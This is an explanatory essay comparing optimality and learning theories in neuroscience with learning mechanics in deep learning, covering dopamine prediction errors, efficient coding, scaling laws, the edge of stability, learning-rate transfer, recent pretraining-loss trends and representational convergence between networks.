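*A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* still defends the older theory that the dopamine signal is a prediction error, measured in how much the animal values the reward. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, suggest a broader version in which dopamine is a general teaching signal, not one specific to value. They presented a cue after the reward instead of before it, and found that inhibiting dopamine neurons at the transition from reward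 to cue prevented the animals from learning about the cue.

The dispute was still open in 2026. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that dopamine responses to a cue emerged after about 25 trials in which the reward was omitted, whereas the drop in dopamine when a reward was missing took about 107. Under the standard prediction-error model, the two should develop together, or the drop should come first. However, according to the paper, a modified model in which animals learn that a reward is coming before they learn when might explain the delay.

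Another experiment favours prediction errors. After animals had learned that a cue predicted a reward, Qian and colleagues gave them extra rewards, some without warning and others after a different cue. If animals learn by looking back from each reward to what came before it, both kinds should weaken the original association equally, since neither follows the original cue. The unannounced rewards weakened it more. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, which defends the causal theory, argues in reply that animals may treat the two cues as similar, so a reward after one still supports the association with the other.

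Each side can therefore explain an awkward result by changing an assumption, one side about how animals keep track of time and the other about how they group cues. There are also other theories. For example, *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* proposes that learning depends on how much information a cue gives about when rewards will come. The four results in the table above are still well established, but they no longer show that the brain calculates $\delta$.

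### The trouble with choosing an objective

Different objectives lead to the same code in vision, as they do with dopamine. Olshausen and Field got similar results with three penalties and expected several other methods to produce edge detectors too, and AlexNet learned them when it was trained to name objects. Edge detectors may be useful for almost any task involving photographs. If so, finding them in the cortex is good evidence about the structure of natural images but poor evidence about the cortex's objective.

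The opposite problem is that a theorist can usually find some objective that fits. Laughlin's rule assumes that the cell should transmit as much information as possible. If the goal were instead to estimate contrast with the smallest average squared error, the slope of the best curve would be proportional to the cube root of how common each contrast is. In the earlier example, a contrast of 25 should then produce 19 per cent of the full response instead of 10. Someone who saw the recordings first could try both goals, keep the one that matched, and claim that the cell was optimal. In the extreme case, any response is optimal if the goal is to produce exactly that response. The same concern applies to optimality accounts of grid cells, which help animals keep track of where they are.

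The fly result has a good defence against this charge because Barlow (1961) proposed the goal twenty years before the measurements. He suggested that relay stations in the senses recode messages to remove redundancy, which is whatever the receiver could have predicted anyway. He also suggested that they might detect signals with a special meaning for the animal, or act as filters controlled by other parts of the nervous system. Either of these might have turned out to describe the fly better.

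Barlow left out a fourth possibility because he found it uninteresting. The relays may be accidents of evolution or development that simply pass signals on. Evolution need not produce the best solution. It modifies what already exists and favours reproduction, which may depend very little on whether a cell transmits 1.72 bits or 2.

In *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, Atick (1992) supports the efficiency principle but argues for it only in some animals and some pathways, because the disadvantage of an inefficient code is less clear in animals than in engineering and probably differs between species. An engineer can calculate how much storage an inefficient code wastes. For an imaginary creature with a billion letters of DNA, Atick shows that a better code would save about 31 megabytes.

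This objection applies less to neurons that adjust during an animal's life, because those adjustments don't require further evolution. Bialek points to experiments in which the nervous system adapted to the statistics of its input in ways that improved efficiency. If a neural code were efficient only by an accident of evolution, it would be unlikely to change in the right direction whenever the input changed.

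### Stating the limits first

Griffiths, who looks for principles in the structure of problems, helped develop resource-rational analysis, which treats the mind's limits as part of the problem. The theorist states the goal, the procedures available to the mind and the resources each one uses, then finds the procedure with the largest expected benefit after subtracting a penalty for those resources. People's behaviour should resemble what that procedure produces, which can be much worse than what an unlimited mind would do.

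For example, suppose that someone has to choose between two options by imagining outcomes and going with the majority. Each imagined outcome favours the better option 70 per cent of the time, and a correct choice earns 100 points. The table shows the average number of points left after paying for the thinking:

| Outcomes imagined | Correct choices | Each costs 1.5 points | Each costs 3 points | Each costs 5 points |
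|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 68.5 | 67.0 | **65.0** |
| 3 | 78.4% | 73.9 | **69.4** | 63.4 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 76.2 | 68.7 | 58.7 |
| 7 | 87.4% | **76.9** | 66.4 | 52.4 |

A person who stops after imagining three outcomes will be wrong more than a fifth of the time, but if imagining each one carries a 3-point penalty, thinking longer would not be worth it. However, a theorist who chooses the penalty after watching people decide can use the table to explain why they stopped at one, three or seven outcomes. The explanation is testable only if the penalty is set independently, for example by measuring how long it takes to imagine an outcome and how much the person loses by waiting.

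Neuroscientists can sometimes measure such limits directly. *The role of sensory adaptation in the retina* relates how the retina codes light to measured limits on its cells, such as how accurately they can signal. Noise is one of the most important limits. Atick notes that removing all redundancy is a mistake when a signal is noisy, because redundancy separates the signal from the noise. The most efficient code for bright light may therefore work poorly in dim light, where the signal is noisier.

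Unless such limits are specified, "code efficiently" can lead to opposite predictions. Laughlin's cell should use all of its voltages equally often, which maximizes the entropy of its output. In Olshausen and Field's system, training made most patterns inactive most of the time, and the entropy of a typical pattern's activity fell from 4.6 bits to 4.0. Both codes are efficient, but under different limits, because the fly's cell has a narrow range and no penalty for using it, whereas the model of the cortex can spread a representation across many patterns and penalizes activity. Some theorists hope to derive such codes from a single objective, as the free-energy principle attempts to do, but they would still have to find out which resources are scarce in each part of the brain.

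## Does training follow laws that can be written down?

Explaining a solution as optimal leaves out how the system reached it. Simon and colleagues start with that process. In April 2026 they argued that learning mechanics, the theory they hope will explain how training shapes a network, is already emerging.

The name comes from physics. Gradients move a network's weights until the loss stops falling, much as forces move an object until they balance. The theory would predict coarse quantities such as the loss, not the path of each weight.

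The paper gives five lines of evidence. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Networks often become easier to describe as they approach infinite size. A few measurable quantities follow short formulas. Researchers can work out what training settings, such as the learning rate, do and separate their effects from everything else. Networks with different designs and data often behave alike, and may develop similar representations.

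### Strong patterns first

The best-known exact solution is for a linear network, which leaves out the step that turns negative totals into zero. Extra layers do not let such a network compute anything new, but they change how it learns. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives the whole course of learning for a network with two layers of weights.

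They split the training data into patterns, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. In a list of living things, for example, one pattern might link all the animals to being able to move, and a weaker one might link the birds to having feathers. The strength of a pattern, $s$, measures how closely its inputs and outputs go together in the data. If the network carries the pattern with strength $a$ in the first layer and $b$ in the second, it has fully learned the pattern when $ab = s$. The two strengths change according to

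$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab)$$

where $\tau$ sets the timescale. Each layer learns at a speed that depends on the other layer's strength. Both start close to zero, so at first neither changes much. As they grow they speed each other up, until the remaining error, $s - ab$, becomes small and learning slows down again. If the two layers start equal, the amount learned, $u = ab$, follows an S-shaped curve:

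$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0}$$

Here $u_0$ is the starting value of $u$. With $u_0 = 0.001$ and $\tau = 1$, patterns of strength 4 and strength 1 develop like this:

| Time | Share learned, strength 4 | Share learned, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% |
| 1.5 | 98% | 2% |
| 2 | 100% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

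The network has half learned the strong pattern at time 1.04 and the weak one at 3.45. The ratio between these times gets closer to four as the starting weights get smaller. A network with only one layer of weights would learn both patterns at the same relative speed and without the slow start, so the order of learning comes from having two layers. The two-layer network's loss stays flat for long periods and then drops as the network learns the next pattern, much as Kunin and colleagues predicted for the waves in modular addition.

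Like many equations in physics, these equations also have a conserved quantity. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the network's output unchanged, and because of this symmetry, $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant throughout training. If $s$ is 2 and the layers start at $a = 1.73$ and $b = 0$, then $a^2 - b^2$ stays at 3. The only positive numbers whose product is 2 and whose squares differ by 3 are 2 and 1, so training must end at $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. Simon and colleagues describe similar conservation laws in nonlinear networks, although real training breaks them slightly because its steps are not infinitely small.

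The exact solution by Saxe and colleagues assumes uncorrelated inputs and a convenient arrangement of starting weights. But its curves were still a good approximation in simulations with small random starting weights. They were also close for a nonlinear network that learned the same task, linking 32 items to 1,000 features. Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem. A linear network cannot learn most of the tasks people want networks to do, so the exact solution is mainly useful as a guide to what to look for in other networks.

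### Lazy and rich networks

Theorists can also simplify a network by assuming that its layers have infinitely many neurons. They can then track the neurons as a population instead of one by one, but the result depends on how they scale the weights. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 200 neurons that learned to imitate a network of three. Multiplying the output by a large number let the loss fall while the weights hardly moved, because many tiny changes added up. Multiplying it by a small number meant the weights had to change much more, and the 200 neurons gathered around the directions used by the other three.

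Researchers call the first kind of training lazy and the second rich. Lazy training is much easier to analyse, and theorists can accurately predict a lazy network's loss on a wide range of tasks. But a lazy network's internal representations barely change, so only rich training can explain how networks acquire useful features.

Many theorists believe that real networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, as a weather forecast on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis, and say it would be false if a network gained some general benefit from being finite that it could not get in any other way.

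### What doubling a network does to the loss

A scaling law relates the loss to a network's size, its data or its computing budget. For size, the simplest version is

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, and researchers find the constants $N_0$ and $\alpha$ by fitting the formula to trained networks. Doubling the size multiplies the loss by $2^{-\alpha}$, whatever the starting size. For example, if $\alpha$ were 0.1, each doubling would multiply the loss by 0.933, a reduction of 6.7 per cent. Ten doublings, which make the network 1,024 times as large, would halve the loss. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, halving the loss would take twenty doublings and a network about a million times as large.

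Text is never fully predictable, so a more realistic formula adds a minimum loss that no network can get below. If the loss is 2 and the minimum is 1, doubling the network reduces only the part above the minimum, from 1 to 0.933. The total falls by 3.3 per cent instead of 6.7. The formula applies only if the network has enough data and training to benefit from its size.

Scaling laws are compact, and a company can fit one to small networks and use it to predict the loss of a larger network before building it. A bad prediction would be obvious. By these standards, scaling laws are among the most successful laws in machine learning, but each applies only within a family of similar designs. They also predict only a network's average error, not what it has learned.

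### Training at the edge of stability

A third result concerns the sharpness of the loss surface, whose height at each setting of the weights is the loss. Sharpness measures how strongly this surface curves in its most curved direction. In a valley with $L = \tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$, the sharpness is $h$ and the slope is $hx$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta h$.

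With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and a sharpness of 15, each step multiplies $x$ by −0.5, so the network jumps across the valley but lands closer to the bottom. With a sharpness of 25, each step multiplies $x$ by −1.5, so a network that starts at 1 goes to −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4, getting further from the bottom each time. The threshold between these cases is a sharpness of $2/\eta$, which is 20 here.

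*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that training reaches the boundary and continues there without failing. In full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples for every step, the sharpness rises until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then stays close to that value. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run. When the researchers lowered the learning rate partway through, the sharpness rose again and stopped near the new, higher value of $2/\eta$. This is good evidence for the law, because the researchers changed the predicted value and the sharpness changed to match it.

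The valley above is too simple to show why training does not diverge, because its curvature is fixed. In the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}yx^2$, the curvature $y$ is a second weight that training can change. The slope in the direction of $y$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, which is never negative, so every swing in $x$ pushes $y$ down. If the network starts at $x = 1$ and $y = 25$ with a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, the swings grow at first, but by the seventh step they have pushed the curvature below $2/\eta = 20$, and they start to shrink. In a real network, something else keeps pushing the sharpness up, and the two effects balance near $2/\eta$.

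In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function that behaves this way and proved that, over a large region of starting points, the final sharpness is just below $2/\eta$. However, nobody has explained quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic nonlinear networks. The law is also clearest for full-batch training, whereas large models learn from small random batches and use more complicated versions of gradient descent.

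### Tuning a large model on a small one

The best learning rate usually changes with the size of the network, and finding it by trial and error on a very large model would cost too much. Theory has helped by explaining how the learning rate should depend on width, the number of neurons in a layer.

Suppose every input to a neuron is 1 and a training step raises each of its weights by 0.001. With 100 inputs, the neuron's total rises by 0.1. With 10,000 inputs, it rises by 10, which is enough to disrupt the network. To keep the rise at 0.1 in the wider network, the training step should change each weight by a hundredth as much.

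The maximal update parameterization, a set of rules for scaling weights and learning rates, applies this reasoning to the whole network. It writes the learning rate as

$$\eta = \eta_0 \times \text{width}^{\,c}$$

and works out the exponent $c$, which is −1 in the example. The aim is for every layer to keep learning features at any width without becoming unstable. Engineers can then find the best $\eta_0$ on a cheap small model and use it for an expensive large one. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment with language models of various widths. Under the usual rules, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider, but under the new rules it hardly changed.

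This $\eta_0$ is the closest thing in machine learning to a lift coefficient, because engineers measure it on a small system and use it to predict how a large one will behave. The transfer works well only if both models are wide enough. The mathematics strictly applies only to infinite width and does not fully explain why ordinary widths are enough.

### What the theory cannot predict

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably predict the exponent of a scaling law in a realistic setting without first training some networks and fitting the curve. Many explanations for scaling laws have been proposed, including the number of dimensions in the data, superposition, and the idea that a network learns many separate skills. All of them can produce a power law, so an explanation that could not predict the exponent would be hard to tell apart from the others.

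They also accept that most large-scale quantities in a network follow no simple law, or do not seem to until someone plots them against the right variable. Researchers who measure hundreds of quantities will find a few that fit a simple curve by chance, as the planets' distances from the Sun fit Titius and Bode's formula, and may mistake these for laws. The edge of stability is unlikely to be such a coincidence, because the same prediction works for different networks and learning rates, and theorists can partly derive it.

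The solved networks also have different limits. Linear networks can compute only linear functions, though their weights interact in complicated ways during training, while lazy networks can compute complicated functions but their training is simple. In real networks both the functions and the training are complicated, and theorists have solved only special cases.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

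A scaling law describes what happens when a network's size changes and the training methods stay the same. In practice the methods keep changing, and OpenAI published strong evidence of this in late 2026.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist gave the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is another name for the usual loss of a language model before later training turns it into an assistant. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. If the text is "I really like chocolate", the loss on the last word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to "chocolate" after seeing "I really like". A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.25 gives 1.39. Log-perplexity is the average of these losses over all the words, or strictly all the tokens.

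overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. A loss of 0.99 is what a model would get by giving every correct token a 37 per cent chance, and 0.76 corresponds to 47 per cent. Pachocki also describes training as building a compressor, because a good predictor can store text in less space. On this measure, the best possible code would need about 1.43 bits for each token with GPT-3.5 and 1.10 with the later model.

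*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fixed scaling law would not produce this acceleration by itself. If a company makes its models larger by the same factor every year, a power law reduces the loss by the same percentage each year, so the yearly drop should gradually shrink.

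As a rough calculation, suppose that loss falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.1 and no minimum above zero. Starting from a loss of 0.9, a company would have to make its model about 1.3 times as large to lower the loss by 0.022 in a year, and about 6.7 times as large to lower it by 0.156. It could also use better methods, better data or a combination of these with a larger model.

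OpenAI's chart plots the loss against the date, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Raschka would like to see it redrawn with the amount of computing on the horizontal axis. That would show whether the newer models lie on the old curve, a lower one or a steeper one. Without that chart, the data neither support nor refute any particular scaling law.

There is also a fairly ordinary explanation for the bend. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a user of the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026. On this account, it applied the accumulated research all at once and started using computing power it had not been able to exploit. If so, the slow period was the unusual one, and the fast period was at least partly catching up. This fits what Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares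 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

The measurements also have problems. OpenAI tested the models on its own code, and Mowshowitz notes that the company admits the sample is small. Models split text into tokens differently, which affects the average loss per token, and the data may not be corrected for this. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

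Other evidence shows that methods matter a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of model designs and public data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At their largest computing budget, better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. They judged the models by their answers to test questions, because losses are hard to compare between models trained on different data.

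An improvement that makes networks of every size three times as efficient shifts a scaling curve without changing its exponent. Other improvements change the exponent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient in small training runs and 4 times as efficient in very large ones. A law fitted to small networks of the old design would underestimate how well large networks of the new design perform. A scaling law can therefore be very accurate for one design without holding for others. In this respect it is more like a lift coefficient measured for one shape of wing than like the equations of airflow, which apply to every shape.

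Even a perfect law for the loss would leave out much of what people mean by intelligence. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52% as fast as the open weight frontier* (Ivanov) estimates that, among openly available reasoning models, capability at a given loss rises about half as fast as the capability of the best models.

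Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and wrote that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after this first stage of training. But knowing the loss doesn't mean knowing which abilities the model will have. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

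### Objections to a theory of deep learning

Many researchers doubt that a general theory of deep learning is possible or worth the effort, since capable people have tried to find one for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks, with their measurable regularities, are recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. These points are true, but they would be true even if the search were going to fail. The learning-rate result is a better answer because it already works.

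Another objection is that a language model is too complicated to understand from first principles. Simon and colleagues agree that such an understanding will take a long time, and they hope for useful theories of the parts in the meantime. That is reasonable for engineering, but for anyone looking for a general principle, separate theories about learning rates, sharpness and width could become the list of unrelated examples that worried Bialek.

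Some sceptics think learning mechanics describes models at the wrong level, since people mostly care about a model's abilities, personality and goals. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning needs a psychology as well as a physics and a biology, and accept that their own theory, the physics, is the furthest from behaviour.

Others say the missing theory is about data, not learning. The linear network shows why this objection is strong, since its equations give the time needed to learn a pattern of strength 4, but the strength comes from the data. Simon and colleagues accept that both theories are necessary. Physicists can usually measure the forces they put into their equations, but nobody yet knows how to measure all the relevant patterns in English.

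The most topical objection is that AI will understand itself before people do, so people have little reason to try. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that AI is unlikely to solve the problem alone, and that overseeing AI systems will require a theory people can understand.

The second part of this reply looks weaker than it did in April 2026. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (2026) reports in *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* that mathematicians at Anthropic used Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. It also reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has contributed to insights about training. Several gaps in learning mechanics are mathematical, such as proving why sharpness rises, and AI systems can now help with problems of that kind. Pachocki thinks that fundamental advances in training could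 come in quick succession as soon as 2027, as they did in mathematics.

But people working with AI produced the Riemann proof, which is what Simon and colleagues expected. The hypothesis also had an exact statement, and a computer could check the proof. Learning mechanics often has no exact statement to prove. Researchers haven't agreed on what a feature is, or on which properties of natural data a theory should describe, so part of their work is deciding what to prove. AI may become good at deciding this too, but solving stated problems is weak evidence that it already is.

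The proof of the Riemann hypothesis strengthens the third part of the reply. It runs to about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and establishes that the hypothesis is true, but nobody could learn why by reading all of it. An AI system might similarly discover a better way to train networks, or even prove that the method works, without giving people a compact explanation.

### Which of these laws could apply to brains?

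The brain may not learn by gradient descent or reduce any single loss. The edge of stability is therefore the least likely of these results to carry over to brains, because the value $2/\eta$ comes directly from the gradient descent step. A brain could also have a limit on how fast it can learn without becoming unstable, but the formula would probably be different.

The reasoning behind learning-rate transfer is more general. If a neuron has a hundred times as many inputs and their synapses all change together, each synapse has to change less, whatever rule controls the changes. Neuroscientists could test whether synapses change less on neurons with more inputs. Even if they do, the exponent relating the size of the change to the number of inputs might differ from the one in artificial networks, because it depends on how closely the changes at different synapses align.

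Saxe and colleagues mention earlier work in which the linear network's stages of learning resembled the development of infants' concepts, with broad distinctions coming before finer ones. Children could learn in this order for other reasons, such as how often adults mention each category. The S-shaped curve does not require gradient descent. It appears whenever two connections in a chain each strengthen in proportion to the other and to the remaining error. The review *Neural networks* (2023) adds that deep linear models can also describe some forms of artificial learning that are not gradient descent on any function.

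Scaling laws are harder to test in brains, because researchers can't grow the same brain at different sizes. Comparing species doesn't solve this, since a mouse and a monkey differ in much more than the number of neurons. But if the exponents come mainly from the structure of data, brains and networks that learn from the same data might improve at similar rates even with different learning rules. Psychologists have long fitted power laws to how people get faster with practice. However, averaging many people who each improve exponentially, but at different rates, can also produce a curve that looks like a power law. Finding the same curve in people and networks would therefore be weak evidence that they learn in the same way.

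## Do separately trained networks represent the world in the same way?

Two networks can reach the same loss using different internal methods, such as the clock and pizza methods for modular addition. If networks converge, such differences should shrink as the networks improve. This is hard to test because a neuron in one network has no particular counterpart in another, and the networks may have different numbers of neurons. Researchers therefore give the networks the same inputs and compare which inputs each network represents as similar.

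### Counting shared neighbours

If each neuron's activation is a coordinate, every input becomes a point, and inputs that a network treats as similar lie close together. For each input, researchers list its $k$ nearest neighbours in network A and in network B, and work out what share of the neighbours appear in both lists. The score is the average over all $n$ inputs:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

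Here $N_A(i)$ is the list for input $i$ in network A, and the top of the fraction counts the neighbours that both lists contain. The table compares a network that has two neurons with one that has three, using five pictures and $k = 2$:

| Picture | Activations in A | Activations in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 1 | 5, 0, 2 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
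| Wolf | 2, 1 | 5, 3, 1 | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2 |
| Cat | 1, 3 | 5, 0, 1 | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Car | 8, 8 | 0, 0, 9 | bus, cat | bus, dog | 1 |
| Bus | 9, 8 | 0, 1, 9 | car, cat | car, dog | 1 |

The networks share eight neighbours out of ten, so the score is 0.8. Two unrelated networks would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 0.5 here, so 0.8 is less impressive than it looks. Both the score and the chance level depend on $k$. With only one neighbour per picture, the chance level falls to 0.25 and the score falls to 0.6, since the dog is closest to the wolf in A and to the cat in B.

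### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) used this measure to compare vision models with language models. The researchers gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to the vision models and the pictures' captions to the language models, then counted shared neighbours with $k = 10$. The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). The vision models were trained on different tasks, such as naming objects, filling in hidden parts of a picture, or matching pictures to captions. For each pair of models, the researchers compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the best match.

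Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. The vision models that had learned from captions matched the language models best, but they matched them less well after further training on naming objects. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more of 19 test tasks were also more like one another.

The highest score between vision and language models was only 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of a picture's ten nearest neighbours were also neighbours of its caption. Chance would give about 0.01, so the models are clearly related, but most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

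"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the analogy, pictures and captions are shadows cast by the world. The paper gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations suit a network that has to do many tasks. A larger network is more likely to be able to reach the best representation. Training also favours simple solutions, which should stop large networks from finding complicated and idiosyncratic ones.

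These reasons suggest that networks will agree, but not what they will agree on. For that, Huh and colleagues analysed an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one word. They considered networks that learn to distinguish things that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data, and if the world is smooth enough, the similarity such a network assigns to two things equals a constant plus their pointwise mutual information:

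$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where $P(a)$ is how common $a$ is and $P(a,b)$ is how often $a$ and $b$ occur together. If snow and skis each turn up 10 per cent of the time, they should coincide 1 per cent of the time by chance. If they actually coincide 4 per cent of the time, their mutual information is ln 4, or about 1.39. In the idealised world, pictures of snow and skis coincide exactly as often as the words do, so a network trained on pictures and a network trained on words learn the same similarities.

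Real pictures and words do not carry exactly the same information. Huh and colleagues note that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and that a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to photograph. If missing information keeps the scores low, fuller captions should raise them, and the researchers found that they did. They also estimated how similar colours are from how often they appear near each other in photographs, and the result roughly matched how language models represent colour words.

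*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the hypothesis says representations converge to, and that similarity depends on the test inputs as well as on the models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that saying a network contains a "model of reality" either means that the network literally knows things or is a metaphor, and that neither reading makes the hypothesis clearer.

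### Which similarity survives a correction?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One of these, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two networks' tables of similarities between all pairs of inputs. When a network has far more neurons than there are test inputs, random points are far apart and each is similar only to itself, so two unrelated wide networks produce similar tables. In simulations, CKA gave unrelated random data scores approaching 0.8.

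Depth causes a second problem. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 pairs of layers to compare, and the best of 576 scores will be fairly high by chance. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so they can appear to converge when they do not.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, then repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. Doing this hundreds of times showed how high a score luck could produce. They set a threshold $\tau$ that luck would exceed only about 5 per cent of the time, and rescaled the real score $s$:

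$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and anything below the threshold becomes zero. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same model families as Huh and colleagues. The table shows how closely each measure of similarity followed the quality of the language model, as a correlation:

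| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an existing correction for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared neighbours, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in shared neighbours, which Huh and colleagues had used for their main result, remained almost unchanged, but the trend in overall arrangement mostly disappeared. There is therefore little evidence that overall arrangements become more alike as models improve. They are still related, since all 204 pairs scored above chance on both kinds of measure.

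Exact distances between close neighbours did not match either. In the example with five pictures, both networks place the dog near the wolf and the cat, but A puts the wolf closer and B puts the cat closer. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, which they name after Plato's student Aristotle: networks converge on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. They caution that no similarity score can be checked against a true scale, and they do not know why neighbours converge when overall arrangements do not.

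The weaker agreement, about which items are neighbours, may be the one that matters. Huh and colleagues defended their measure by pointing out that a network may have little need to represent precisely how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. But the evidence now supports only this weaker agreement, and a shared model of reality sounds like more than that.

### Joining two networks together

Model stitching tests how similar two networks' representations are by joining the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B. Researchers insert a simple connecting layer between them and train only that layer. If the combined network performs well, B's later layers can evidently use what A's early layers produce.

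Huh and colleagues trace the method to Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), who joined a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places and found that the result still performed well. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) reports that networks of the same design with different random starting weights can be joined at any layer with little loss of accuracy. The same was true of a network trained on labelled pictures and one trained without labels. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), a network that classified pictures of faces could use features from a network trained on general photographs, with a relative drop in accuracy of 3 per cent.

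However, a trained connecting layer might translate between quite different representations. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that they could join a late layer of one small image network to a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. The early layer's normal input should look very different from the late layer's output, so they suspect that the connecting layer found some other input that happened to give the right answers. Good performance after stitching may therefore overstate how similar two networks are.

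Joining networks without training a connecting layer is a stricter test. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes one such method, zero-shot stitching. Huh and colleagues explain that it relies on the similarities between items, which can match across networks even when the activations do not, and that it allowed the first half of a model trained on English to work with the second half of one trained on French. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes work that went further, translating between the representations of different models without any examples of the same item in both. This is possible only if the two sets of representations have a similar enough shape to be aligned without knowing which items correspond.

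### The same noise, the same picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To create a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. If the steps add no randomness, the starting noise determines the picture.

In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave the same noise to several diffusion models with different designs and training procedures. The models often produced nearly identical pictures. The researchers compared each pair of models on 10,000 samples of noise, using a program that detects copied images. Even for the least similar pair, the program rated the two pictures as close matches about 70 per cent of the time.

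All of these models had trained on the same collection of small photographs, and their task has a single best answer. If a noisy picture is equally likely to have come from an original where a certain pixel's brightness is 100 or one where it is 200, the guess with the smallest average squared error is 150. The training pictures determine every such guess, so models that do the task well have to behave alike. Models trained on very few pictures matched because they had memorised those pictures. With more training pictures, the models stopped matching, then matched again as they began to produce pictures that were not in the training set.

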